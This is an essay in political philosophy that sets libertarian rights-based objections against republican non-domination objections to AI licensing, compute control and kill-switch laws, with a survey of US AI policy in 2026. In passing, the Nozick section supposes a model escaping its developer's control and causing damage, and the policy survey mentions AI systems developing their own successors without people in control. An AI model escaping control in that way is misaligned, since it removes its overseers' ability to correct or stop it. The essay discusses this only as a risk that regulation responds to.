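# Republican and libertarian objections to compute control and AI licensing

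## The policies in dispute and the two objections

The republican and libertarian objections to AI regulation both appeal to freedom to oppose laws that would restrict who may build or run the most capable AI systems. Some of these laws regulate the models themselves, for instance by forbidding a company to train or release one without a permit. Others regulate compute, meaning the chips, data centres and processing time used to train and run models. Libertarians object that such laws stop people from doing things they have a right to do. Republicans, in the philosophical sense unrelated to the US party, object when a law puts some people at the mercy of others. The two objections are easy to confuse because both camps talk about freedom and often oppose the same bill.

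Most of the proposals target frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Legislators often identify these by the amount of computation used to train them.

### Why governments look to compute

Developing an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. The now familiar version of the case for regulating compute rather than the other inputs comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and others, nineteen researchers in all, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They credit T. Hwang with an early version of the idea in 2018.

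The case for controlling compute begins with its importance to AI development. Between 2010 and early 2023, the computation used to train notable machine-learning systems doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of some 350 million. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two years or a little longer, so most of that growth came from developers buying more chips. They kept buying because a model's errors on its training task fall smoothly and predictably as compute, data and model size increase. A government that can decide who gets very large amounts of compute can therefore largely decide who trains a frontier model.

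It can also do this in practice, because large-scale compute is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, to take a 2023 example, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling. The buildings cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and a power supply. Only around 140 data centres in 2023 were in the size class that developers used to train GPT-4.

Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. But once somebody has published an algorithm, anybody can copy it for almost nothing, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Officials can also count chips and measure what each one can do, so a legislature can write a numerical threshold into a statute. They have no such measure for talent, and Sastry and colleagues add that civil liberties such as privacy and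 freedom of association rightly limit how far a state may control researchers. By comparison, compute seems like an input that a government can regulate while leaving people alone, though a libertarian would dispute that because every chip belongs to somebody.

Finally, very few companies supply compute. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google owned most of the data centres that could train a large model. These shares date from 2020 to 2023 and will have changed since, but such concentration makes compute control attractive because a government that can direct a handful of firms does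 not need to police thousands of laboratories.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. A regulator who knows where the chips are still doesn't know what they are computing. To find out, it needs the data centre's owner to monitor customers and report on them, which reduces the customers' privacy. Small specialised models can be dangerous while using little compute, and developers may learn to spread a training run over many sites. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, people can run copies that no regulator will find.

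That last point is also the main reason for regulating training at all. In most industries, the law applies only once there is a harmful product or a harmful use. Sastry and colleagues argue that this is too late for frontier models, because thieves can steal the weights, copies are hard to trace, and a model could cause serious harm inside the company that built it before any release. So they want regulators to step in earlier, much as governments already control nuclear material and the precursors of chemical weapons. The argument is reasonable on its own terms, but it extends the law from harmful acts to the preparations for them. Much of the dispute over freedom starts with that extension, because a training run by itself usually injures nobody.

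The paper recommends limiting compute control by exempting small-scale computing, using advance controls only against risks that justify them, reviewing the controls periodically, and attaching substantive and procedural safeguards to all of them. It lists threats to privacy and the concentration of power among the risks of such control, and its authors disagree about which measures are desirable.

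### The instruments

A transparency duty requires a developer to publish or report something, such as a safety plan or a serious incident. The developer can still train and release what it likes.

Unlike a mandatory test, a licence requirement forbids an activity until an authority permits it, so the activity remains forbidden if the agency does nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require a federal office, CAISI, to evaluate each frontier model before release. The office could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could proceed. The institute objects that such a rule binds only as far as the office has the staff to keep up, though a libertarian might well consider that limit the rule's best feature.

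The word "licence" also appears in proposals that don't require developers to have one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would make rules, receive incident reports and license the outside evaluators who check developers' work, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office.

Unlike a licence requirement, a power to block releases lets developers proceed unless an authority orders them to stop. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators had put such a power into a draft bill. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Representative Lieu's office, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a similar power over models already in use. It would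 require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a system that could cause a catastrophe.

A moratorium bans a kind of activity for everybody, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Nobody can apply for an exception, so no official has applicants to favour or punish. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released a letter in November suggesting that Congress consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people in control.

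The remaining policies apply to compute. Chip export controls require firms to get a licence before selling advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries or buyers. Customer checks require cloud providers to find out who is renting their chips and, in some versions, to report very large jobs to the government. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for such checks on foreign customers in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Controls built into chips are technical rather than legal. A manufacturer might limit how many chips can work together, make chips that can be disabled remotely, or design a cluster so that a large training run starts only when several parties agree. In 2024 these controls were mostly proposals.

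Legislators can also combine the two kinds of policy in one statute. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office and provided for oversight of frontier models, chips and cloud services.

### US policy in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires AI developers in general to hold a licence before they train or release a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose transparency duties on frontier developers, and Illinois has also passed a frontier-safety law, SB 315. Montana instead passed a right-to-compute law in 2025 that requires its government to justify restrictions on computing. Federal reviews of frontier models are voluntary under an executive order, although the government did issue an order against one developer, Anthropic, in June. A House draft that followed the executive order by a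 few days would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July its sponsors proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would override state law only on the catastrophic risks the bill covers, according to Representative Trahan's office. In the Senate, a kill-switch bill from John Kennedy, a proposal from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley were competing in September, and senators expected none of them to move, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers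 of the next Congress. Chris Van Hollen, who is running for Senate majority leader, has since proposed mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and stronger export controls, according to Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*. Democrats argue that the growth of AI demands action, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (4 December 2026).

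### The two objections

Suppose Congress passes a licensing law. A developer has used her own money to rent 20,000 chips for three months from a willing provider, and she wants to train a model. The law forbids her to start until an agency approves.

The libertarian objection is that the law stops people from doing something they have a right to do. On this view, people may use what they own or rent in any way that does not wrong somebody else, and the state may use force against them only to prevent or remedy wrongs such as violence, theft and fraud. Running a calculation is none of these. Even if the agency publishes its criteria, answers within a week and approves nearly everyone, the libertarian will still say that she should not have had to ask for permission. To answer the objection, a defender of the law has to show that the training run itself wrongs someone, or that it creates a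 danger to others so grave that preventing it counts as protecting their rights. Libertarians disagree about how grave the danger would have to be.

Republicans ask who can stop a developer, under what rule, and whether she can challenge them. Under one possible scheme, the agency must approve any training run that passes a published test, give reasons if it refuses, and defend a refusal before a court that can overturn it. The developer may still lose, and losing will harm her greatly, but no official can refuse her at will. Under another, the head of the agency may refuse any application "in the national interest", without reasons or appeal. Even if he approves every request he gets, she has to keep his favour, and she may think twice before criticising him in public. Republicans call her position domination, which means being subject to someone's power to interfere at will and with impunity,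 whether or not that person uses it.

Libertarians condemn the first of these agencies, but republicans need not, though they may still find it slow, expensive or useless. Republicans may also object where most libertarians would not. If the cloud company that rents out the chips may cut off a customer whenever it likes, without giving a reason, a republican has the same worry about the company as about an official with that power. Most libertarians would say that the company is free to choose its customers, provided that it keeps its contracts.

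"Republican" here refers to a tradition that goes back to Rome, where writers contrasted the free citizen with the slave, who lived under another person's power even if his master was kind. Machiavelli and the English opponents of the Stuart kings took up the idea. In the late twentieth century the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived it, and Pettit developed it into a systematic theory of freedom and government. A member of the US Republican Party may accept that theory, or the libertarian one, or neither.

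Libertarians usually define freedom as the absence of interference, but so do many people who are not libertarians. Thomas Hobbes held that a man is free so far as nothing external hinders him, but he defended a sovereign with almost unlimited power. Jeremy Bentham thought that every law takes away some liberty, but he spent much of his life proposing laws because he judged that the good ones justified the loss of liberty. Either of them could have agreed that a licence makes the developer less free and still supported it. The libertarian objection therefore needs a claim about the developer's rights as well as a definition of freedom.

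## Freedom from interference and the libertarian case for unrestricted computing

Freedom as non-interference is the view that people are free to the extent that others do not interfere with what they could otherwise do. Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1959) calls this negative liberty and contrasts it with positive liberty, which means being one's own master. On the negative view, only other people can make someone unfree, so being unable to jump ten feet into the air does not make a man unfree.

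Hobbes defined unfreedom more narrowly, because he did not count fear among the external hindrances that make a man unfree. In his view, a man who throws his cargo overboard to save the ship acts freely, and so does a subject who obeys the law because he fears the penalty. Taken strictly, this means that a law threatening unlicensed developers with prison leaves them free to train models until they are imprisoned. Bentham counted the threat itself as a loss of liberty, and Lagerspetz (1998), in *Seitsemän vapauskäsitystä* ("Seven conceptions of freedom"), argues that the two men were using different notions of liberty. Debates about licensing follow Bentham, which is reasonable, because a threat that nobody dares to test stops people about as effectively as physical restraint.

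Negative liberty depends on how much others interfere, not on who they are. Berlin pointed out that a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects more of it than a democracy leaves its citizens. By this standard, people have more freedom in computing under a dictator who lets anyone buy chips and train models than under an elected parliament that requires a permit.

### Measuring freedom and asserting rights

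If freedom is the absence of interference, one can weigh how much freedom a law takes away against how much it protects, roughly as Bentham did. Berlin also accepted that a state must restrict some people to protect others, and he quoted the saying that freedom for the pike is death for the minnows. But he insisted that someone who gives up liberty for the sake of equality has less liberty than before, even though he may be doing the right thing.

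Ian Carter tried to measure freedom precisely in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). Roughly, a person's overall freedom depends on how many combinations of actions other people leave open to her, and how probable it is that they will. He later used the same idea against the republicans. On such a measure, a restriction can easily increase overall freedom. Cato Unbound's *Liberal Republicanism, Moving Pictures, and Why Freedom Isn’t the Same as Goodness*, written from a libertarian standpoint, gives the example that people have more freedom when everyone drives by known traffic rules and they don't crash into each other.

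An AI licensing law might protect more freedom than it takes away. Suppose it stops fifty companies from training models, and one of those models would have helped criminals cut off electricity to ten million people. The law would remove some of the companies' options but preserve far more for those ten million people. Whether a real law would have this effect is a hard empirical question that the definition of freedom does not settle.

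The definition of interference matters for accidents. Berlin first ties coercion to deliberate interference, but then judges oppression by the part other people play in frustrating someone's wishes, whether they intend it or not. If only deliberate acts count, a blackout that a developer causes accidentally takes away nobody's freedom, and a law that prevents it can only reduce total freedom. That seems a poor way to judge safety rules, so anyone applying this measure to AI policy should count unintentional harms too.

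The arguments above treat freedom as something people can have more or less of. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) starts instead from rights, which he understands as side constraints, or limits on what anyone may do to a person, even in pursuit of a good end. He imagines a mob, enraged by a crime, that will kill and burn its way through a town unless somebody punishes a man who is innocent of it. Punishing him would reduce the number of rights violations, so a person who only wanted fewer violations would have to do it. Nozick calls that position a "utilitarianism of rights". He holds that nobody may punish the man, because each person must refrain from violating rights, whatever others are about to do.

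The economist Murray Rothbard held a stricter version, in which any state violates rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, meeting Rothbard led Nozick to look for a theory that kept the rights but allowed a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts.

A developer with a right to train a model would have no duty to refrain from training it, and everyone else would have an enforceable duty not to stop her. A government that respects this right may not stop her even if stopping her would increase total freedom in the country. Bentham, Berlin and Carter do not support that conclusion, so anyone who objects to licensing on principle has to rely on the claim that developers have this right.

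### The argument and its premises

The libertarian objection then runs as follows.

1. Owning a computer and using it to train a model violates nobody's rights.
2. A licence requirement restricts this activity by threat of force.
3. Force is permissible only to prevent or remedy violations of rights.
4. So the licence requirement is wrong, however democratic its source.

The claim that a licence requirement rests on force is hard to deny. The usual penalty may be a fine, but a company that ignores it can have its money seized, and a director who resists can be jailed. Some AI policy doesn't rest on force, though, such as a government's refusal to buy models from unlicensed developers.

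Nozick defends the limit on force by appealing to the separateness of persons. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, and the same person gets the benefit. When the state makes one person suffer so that others may gain, there is no larger being called society that both bears the loss and gets the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a gap in this argument. Even if one person's gains cannot cancel another's losses, it follows only that there is no good reason to impose the loss, not that imposing it wrongs the person who bears it. Nozick asserts this second claim without noticing that it is separate.

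He also left open a possible exception for disasters, saying in a footnote that he hopes to avoid the question of whether people may violate rights to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". This is an important omission because supporters of licensing talk mostly about catastrophes. A libertarian must either allow the exception, which may already mean accepting some licensing laws, or be willing to let the catastrophe happen.

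Nozick argues that being greatly affected by a decision does not by itself entitle people to a say in it. If he is right, the public is not entitled to a vote on frontier AI merely because it may affect everyone. He gives the example of a woman with four suitors, whose choice will change all four of their lives but should not be put to a vote among the five of them. Similarly, neighbours who borrow a bus for a year and come to depend on it do not gain a vote on whether the owner may take it back. These examples are persuasive, but only because the woman and the bus owner are acting within their rights. Nozick sets aside acts of aggression before he asks what is left for people to vote on. If a training run endangers the public, the public is not in the position of a rejected suitor, so the argument against a vote depends on whether training a model violates anyone's rights.

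Some libertarians would question that premise because of the training data. Nozick notes that libertarians disagree about whether copyright is legitimate, so they will also disagree about whether a developer who trains on copied books has wronged their authors. But a court can award damages for that without anyone having to license the model, so it is a much smaller difficulty for the libertarian case than risk is.

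### Nozick on risky acts

Legislators propose licences because a model might cause harm, not because training it is itself harmful. Anyone judging these licences by a theory of rights therefore has to decide whether imposing a mere risk of harm on people violates their rights. Nozick admits that the natural-rights tradition offers no principled way to decide this.

Under a natural rights theory, a limit on expected harm (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size) would be either unworkably low or arbitrary. Defenders of natural rights think that stealing a penny violates a person's rights, so the limit could be no higher than a penny. A one-in-a-billion chance of a $10 million injury already has an expected harm of one cent, so hardly anyone could drive a car or light a stove near other people. A higher limit would be workable, but the theory gives no reason to choose one amount over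 another.

In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), Rothbard argued that once a person's risky behaviour justifies force against him, there is no limit to what others may forbid. He allowed force only against an actual invasion of someone's person or property, or a direct threat of one. This rule is clear, but it leaves people defenceless against an irreparable disaster that comes without warning.

Nozick thought society could treat a risky act in three ways. It could forbid the act and punish people for it even when no harm results. It could permit the act as long as the person compensates anyone she harms. Or it could permit the act as long as she compensates everyone she puts at risk, whether or not the harm occurs.

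Nozick gives several reasons why compensating victims, which seems the natural libertarian answer, isn't always enough. Suppose a stranger tells a man, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do, I will pay you $2,000." Even if $2,000 fully makes up for a broken arm, the man will spend the month afraid. If the law allowed such assaults, many people who were never assaulted would live in the same fear, and nobody would compensate them. Society may therefore forbid acts that people dread even when they know they will be compensated. Some injuries also can't be made up for with money, and some people couldn't afford the compensation they would owe.

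Nozick argues that fear alone doesn't justify a ban, because an act must cross the boundary of somebody's rights before the question of forbidding it arises. On this view, public anxiety about AI would not justify stopping a training run that threatened nobody's person or property.

So many ordinary activities add to other people's risks that a society would not be very free if it banned them for everyone who couldn't pay for the harm they might cause. But Nozick also asks why some people should bear the burden of other people's freedom. He gives the example of an epileptic who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. A ban on his driving would deprive him of something almost everyone else has. Nozick argues that others may forbid him to drive but must compensate him for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. He calls this the principle of compensation and concedes that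 he has not worked out its details.

The principle helps AI companies less than one might expect. Nozick says that neighbours may stop a manufacturer from using a very efficient but dangerous process and owe him nothing. He loses his most profitable option, but he can still earn a living in the same ways as everyone else. A large AI company forbidden to train its next frontier model seems to be in much the same position. The principle would help a student or a small firm if a law took away ordinary computing, which is now as much a part of normal life as driving.

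Nozick is more critical of what he calls preventive restraint, restricting people (through gun control, for example) to reduce the risk that they will violate others' rights. He suggests that such restraint may be legitimate when the danger comes from a process already under way, but not when it depends on someone's later decision to do wrong. Applied to AI, this would separate accidents from misuse. If a model might escape its developer's control and cause damage by itself, others may have grounds to stop the training, but if the only danger is that a customer will later use the model to commit fraud, the state should punish the customer. The distinction is harder to apply to a model that makes its own choices, since Nozick was thinking only of decisions by people.

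### A worked example

Suppose a developer expects to earn $500 million from a training run, but there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the resulting system will kill a million people in a country of 300 million. She and her insurers can pay at most $60 billion. If each death counts as a $10 million loss, these illustrative numbers give a possible harm of $10 trillion and an expected harm of $1 billion.

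If the law makes her compensate only actual victims, she faces a one in ten thousand chance of losing her $60 billion, which is an expected cost of $6 million. She will go ahead with the run because it earns her $500 million, even though it imposes an expected cost of $1 billion on strangers. If the disaster happens, her money covers 0.6% of the loss, and the dead receive nothing. Nozick suggests that people could sell their rights to such payments while they are still alive, but here those rights would be nearly worthless because she could pay so little of what she owed.

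The law could instead make her pay everyone she puts at risk. Each resident has a one-in-three-million chance of dying, an expected loss of about $3.33. Paying that to 300 million people costs $1 billion, so she would abandon the run unless it were worth more than that to her. This gives her the right incentive, but somebody has to estimate the risk in advance and collect the money, and Nozick expected the cost of doing this for risky acts in general to be enormous. It would be more practical for a few dozen frontier training runs, although the body that set the price would closely resemble a regulator.

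I think a libertarian who follows Nozick can accept a ban in this case.

The deaths would plainly violate the victims' rights, and the victims have not agreed to the risk. Nobody could compensate them, the developer could not pay even if money were enough, and the harm could occur without wrongdoing by anyone else. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected harm would be only $10,000, and a ban would be much harder to defend. A ban becomes legitimate somewhere between those two probabilities, but the theory does not specify where. Nobody can yet measure such a probability for a real training run either, so libertarians with the same principles may reach opposite conclusions about the same law.

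Repetition makes the problem worse. If developers do a thousand such runs, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5%. Nozick saw that a set of acts may be intolerable even if each would be acceptable alone, and that choosing which to allow seems to require a central authority. He had the same worry about a proposal for tradable pollution permits, which he called elegant, because somebody has to set the total.

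Accepting a ban on a dangerous run is still different from accepting a licence requirement, which also stops harmless runs until an official approves them. The closest parallel in Nozick's book is his discussion of people who punish criminals privately. He lets others resist a private punisher who has not shown that his methods are reliable, even if they are. A supporter of licensing could argue that an untested frontier model deserves the same treatment. The libertarian can answer that a private punisher uses force on somebody, whereas a developer runs calculations on her own chips. The strength of that answer again depends on how dangerous the calculations are.

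### Why libertarians usually prefer liability

Under a liability rule, developers may do as they like without prior approval but must pay for the harm they cause. A developer knows more about her model than an agency does, and the prospect of damages gives her a reason to use that knowledge. An agency, by contrast, faces few consequences for wrongly refusing a safe model, because the people who would have benefited rarely find out what they missed.

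Lawsuits work best when each victim has lost a lot. In his discussion of pollution, Nozick notes that nobody will sue over a loss of twenty cents, even if everyone in the United States has lost that much. He suggests letting lawyers sue on behalf of the whole public and distribute the proceeds. The same arrangement might work when an AI system does slight damage to millions of people.

Under compulsory insurance, an insurer will examine a developer before covering her and will charge more if her methods are careless. But the requirement also forbids her to act until an insurer agrees. Libertarians tend to mind this less than a government licence because insurers compete, and one that turns away safe customers loses business. No insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss from the run in the example, so requiring full insurance would amount to a ban.

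In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this. Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse, so that developers pay in advance for disasters too large for them to compensate. Suppose the run also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a minor accident of the same type. Damages of $10 billion for that accident would raise the developer's expected bill by $1 billion, and she could pay them. The proposal fits the libertarian preference for acting after a harm has occurred, but not the view that damages should only repair the loss. It also depends on minor accidents coming before major ones. If the first accident is the catastrophe, a libertarian who accepts Nozick's account of risk has reason to consider a prohibition.

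### Cohen's objection about property

The philosopher G. A. Cohen rejected the contrast drawn so far between licensing, as interference, and private ownership, as the absence of it. If a man tries to pitch his tent in somebody else's garden, the police will remove him, which is interference even if it is justified. Similarly, a guard will stop a researcher who walks into a data centre and starts using the chips without permission. Property law, like licensing law, restricts which machines people may use and is backed by force.

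Cohen extended the point to money. Berlin had said that a man too poor to buy a loaf of bread or a journey counts as unfree only if one accepts a certain theory about what made him poor. Cohen replied that no theory is necessary. A woman who boards a train without the fare can sit in it until it arrives, but the staff will make her get off. Money removes this interference, so Cohen compared having it to having a licence. On this view, a country without AI licensing still requires permission for frontier training, and people get that permission by being rich enough to buy or rent the chips.

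Libertarians can reply by defining interference in terms of rights. Nozick treats voluntary action similarly. He says that a worker whose only alternative is starvation still accepts a job voluntarily, provided that everyone who shaped the worker's options acted within their rights. On a rights-based definition of interference, a guard who keeps strangers away from the chips does not reduce their freedom, because they never had a right to use the chips. Cohen thought that this distorted the word "freedom", because it would mean that a justly convicted murderer does not lose his freedom when he is imprisoned.

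Even if one accepts the definition, it has a drawback, because nobody can tell whether a licence requirement reduces the developer's freedom without first deciding whether she has a right to train the model unlicensed. Someone who thinks she has no such right can say that the requirement leaves her as free as before, just as the guard leaves the strangers as free as before. She can't respond that she is defending freedom, because what counts as freedom now depends on the rights in dispute.

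She could return to Berlin's definition, which does not depend on rights. But then the guard counts as interference too, and she has to show that private ownership leaves people with more freedom overall. The essay in Cato Unbound takes this approach. It rejects Cohen's view that the total amount of freedom stays constant, and argues that property rules, like traffic rules, increase freedom by keeping people out of each other's way. That is plausible, but a supporter of licensing can make a similar claim for a licensing law, and the two would have to settle the matter with evidence.

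This does not defeat the four-step argument, because none of its steps refers to freedom. But the argument still requires a reason why chip owners may use their chips without anyone's permission. Nozick traces ownership back through voluntary exchanges to the first person who justly acquired the thing, but says he will not formulate the full principle for how people first come to own things.

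## Freedom from arbitrary power and the republican case against some forms of control

A developer who relies on the libertarian argument has to show that she may use her chips without anyone's permission. The republican argument depends on her relation to whoever could stop her, and above all on whether that person could do it whenever he liked, regardless of how she came to own the chips.

Under Pettit's (1996) definition in *Freedom as Antipower*, one person dominates another to the extent that he has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other could make.

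Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts as interference removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agency that orders a data centre to cut off a developer removes her option of training a model there. If it fines her instead, it replaces that option with training the model and paying a fine. If it tells her falsely that the law forbids her project, it misrepresents the option. Accidents don't count as interference. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, which applies Pettit's definition to the companies behind social media and advertising algorithms, gives the example of a Metro passenger who unknowingly takes another passenger's favourite seat, which gets in her way but does her no injustice.

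An official can interfere at will if only his own preference decides the matter. A clerk who must reject every unsigned application cannot interfere at will, however many applications he rejects. An official can interfere with impunity if he need not fear a penalty or a reversal. He can still refuse an application without grounds, but not with impunity, if a court would quickly overturn the refusal and his superiors would then dismiss him.

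Domination comes in degrees, as Pettit explains in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. A dominating power may be lasting or momentary, and its holder may face serious consequences for using it or almost none. An official who would cause a scandal by refusing a popular applicant has less power over her than an official nobody is watching.

### The kindly master

Roman writers illustrated the idea with a slave whose master is gentle and gullible, an example Pettit retells in Persuasion's *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*. The master never interferes, and the slave does nearly everything he wants, but only because his master lets him. The master could have him whipped tomorrow without giving a reason or facing a penalty, so all three of Pettit's conditions hold.

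If freedom were just the absence of interference, this slave would be freer than the slaves of a cruel master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes an even odder consequence, that a slave who learns to avoid more and more beatings by reading his master's moods would gradually become freer. Republicans say that his life gets better but that he gains no freedom until somebody changes the laws or customs that give the master his power.

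Pettit's modern example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Norwegian law lets her husband Torvald decide where she goes and whom she meets, but he adores her and lets her do as she likes. In *Enjoying freedom of will and freedom of status*, Pettit compares her to a horse on a slack rein, which goes where it pleases while the rider stays in the saddle.

A state can also be a kindly master. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the American colonies, but declared that it still had the right to tax them as it wished. Joseph Priestley objected in 1769 to the power itself, however small the tax, because a power that could make the colonists pay one penny could also make them pay their last. Similarly, if an AI agency had approved all of its first two hundred applications, a republican would still ask what would have happened if it had wanted to refuse one.

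A developer can be dominated without feeling dominated. Pettit holds that someone who finds out only afterwards that another person had arbitrary power over her was unfree in the meantime. But the person with the power must know about it. If an old emergency law lets a minister close data centres but everyone in the government has forgotten it, on Pettit's account nobody has the power until somebody remembers the law.

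Some critics reply that this account of freedom is just an indirect way of describing how probable interference is. If they are right, the problem for a slave with a kind master is that the master may change his mind.

### Interference without domination

Republicans also hold that someone can interfere without dominating. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only with twenty-four hours' notice, even if she pleads. When she does plead at midnight, he refuses. He is interfering with her, but on her instructions, so she remains in charge.

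Pettit thinks that the state can make laws that restrict its citizens without being their master, if they share equally in controlling it. Republicans add that law also creates freedom, because without it everyone would be at the mercy of whoever was stronger. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that "where there is no law, there is no freedom".

This claim lets republicans accept regulation that libertarians reject, but the cupboard example only partly supports it. Andrea wrote the instructions herself and can cancel them with a day's notice, whereas a developer who voted against a licensing law neither wrote it nor can cancel it. The law is like Bob only if the developer's small share in controlling the state protects her about as well as Andrea's complete control over Bob protects Andrea. Pettit needs a good deal of further theory to make that plausible.

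### What makes power arbitrary

Republicans traditionally call a master's power arbitrary because it is unchecked. It can still be predictable, since an experienced slave can predict his master rather well. A minister whom nobody can check also has arbitrary power, even if he decides every case wisely. Pettit distinguishes this arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference, which suggests bad decisions.

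Republicans disagree about what kind of check is enough, and there are three main accounts.

In *What counts as arbitrary power?* (2012), the political theorist Frank Lovett argues that power is arbitrary unless effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows what they are. He calls this a procedural account and defends it against Pettit's.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit instead argued that power is not arbitrary if something forces whoever holds it to track the relevant interests and ideas of the people they interfere with.

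In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit instead argues that power dominates people if they do not themselves control it. McBride's *Freedom as non-domination* (2015) gives two reasons for the change. A benevolent dictator might serve everybody's interests while giving them no say, and a government might follow strict rules in discriminating against a particular group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the change as one of wording, and the 1997 account already required that the power-holder be forced to track people's interests. But the three accounts can give different answers about whether the same agency dominates people.

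In a hypothetical country, nobody may train a large AI model without a permit from a Training Permit Office. The table compares four ways of running the office.

| How the office decides | Lovett (rules) | Pettit 1997 (interests) | Pettit 2012 (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director grants or refuses permits as she pleases. | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| An unelected government has decreed that only the five largest companies get permits. Independent judges enforce the decree to the letter. | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
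| Unelected experts set a clear safety test. Judges strike down any test that neglects the interests of the people affected, but those people can neither vote on the test nor challenge it. | Not arbitrary | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| An elected legislature sets a clear safety test, and anyone affected can challenge the test or a decision in court. | Not arbitrary | Not arbitrary | Not arbitrary |

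The decree that favours five companies resembles a case Lovett describes, in which a powerful group agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially, because the rules will benefit it anyway. Lovett thinks this leaves the other groups less dominated, and he has a point. Before the decree, a small developer didn't know what the government would do to her. Now she knows that she can't train a large model and that no official can demand a favour from her in return for a permit.

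Lovett goes much further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination*, he claims that even South African apartheid might have stopped being a system of domination if it had kept strictly to explicit rules, though he thinks it would still have been oppressive because of other political evils. On his account, the small developer can complain that she was treated unfairly but not that she was made less free, even though the people who shut her out consulted only themselves. Pettit's accounts seem to handle her case better.

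Pettit's two accounts differ on the office run by experts. The office's tests must serve people's interests, and on a simple reading the 1997 account requires nothing more. But the public depends entirely on the judges to enforce that requirement, and McBride points out that citizens who give a supreme court all control of the state expose themselves to domination by the court. Pettit might have agreed in 1997, since he already thought that nobody can find out what people's interests are without letting them speak for themselves.

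The control account also has a weakness, because hardly any citizen literally controls a modern state. If republicans reply that each citizen needs only a fair share of control, they must decide what is fair before they can tell who is dominated. Rights-based definitions of interference have a similar problem. Pettit, however, wants to describe domination without relying on a theory of justice.

These disputes matter less in a working democracy, where an agency that follows published rules from an elected legislature and has to defend its decisions in court will usually count as non-arbitrary on every account. They matter more for those outside the electorate. A foreign company that wants to buy American chips, for example, may face clear and impartial rules that it had no part in making. It is safest to ask both whether rules constrain the agency and whether the people subject to it have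 any control over those rules.

### The argument and its limits

The republican objection to some forms of AI regulation can now take the form of an argument.

1. Under some forms of regulation, an official could forbid a training run at will and with impunity.
2. People subject to such a power are unfree to that extent, even if the official always gives permission.
3. A state wrongs people if it makes them unfree in this way, in choices that matter, when it could achieve its purpose without doing so.
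4. So those forms of regulation wrong people, however good the official's decisions turn out to be.

Premise 1 is about legal powers, so one has to check it law by law, including the law behind the US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026. Premise 2 comes from the example of the kindly master, and anyone who thinks that master's slave is free will reject it.

Premise 3 limits the argument to choices that matter. In Pettit's view, domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, the choices that people need for a flourishing life in their society. In his example, lifeguards hired by a town council would dominate the people on a beach if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Almost everyone can swim at a public beach, unlike training a frontier model. Pettit lists speech, association, and owning and trading property among the basic liberties,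 and says that the list changes with technology. Ordinary computing probably belongs on it by now, but it is much less clear that a $500 million training run does. Pettit also holds that the domination of a company matters only because of its effect on individual people.

The republican case is rather weak if it rests only on the lost training run. It is stronger if it includes what else an official could do with the power to deny permits. If an official can ruin a company by withholding a permit, its founder has reason to stay quiet about the official's other policies, and its employees may have reason to avoid political causes the official opposes. The power can therefore threaten freedom of speech and political association, which any list of basic liberties would include.

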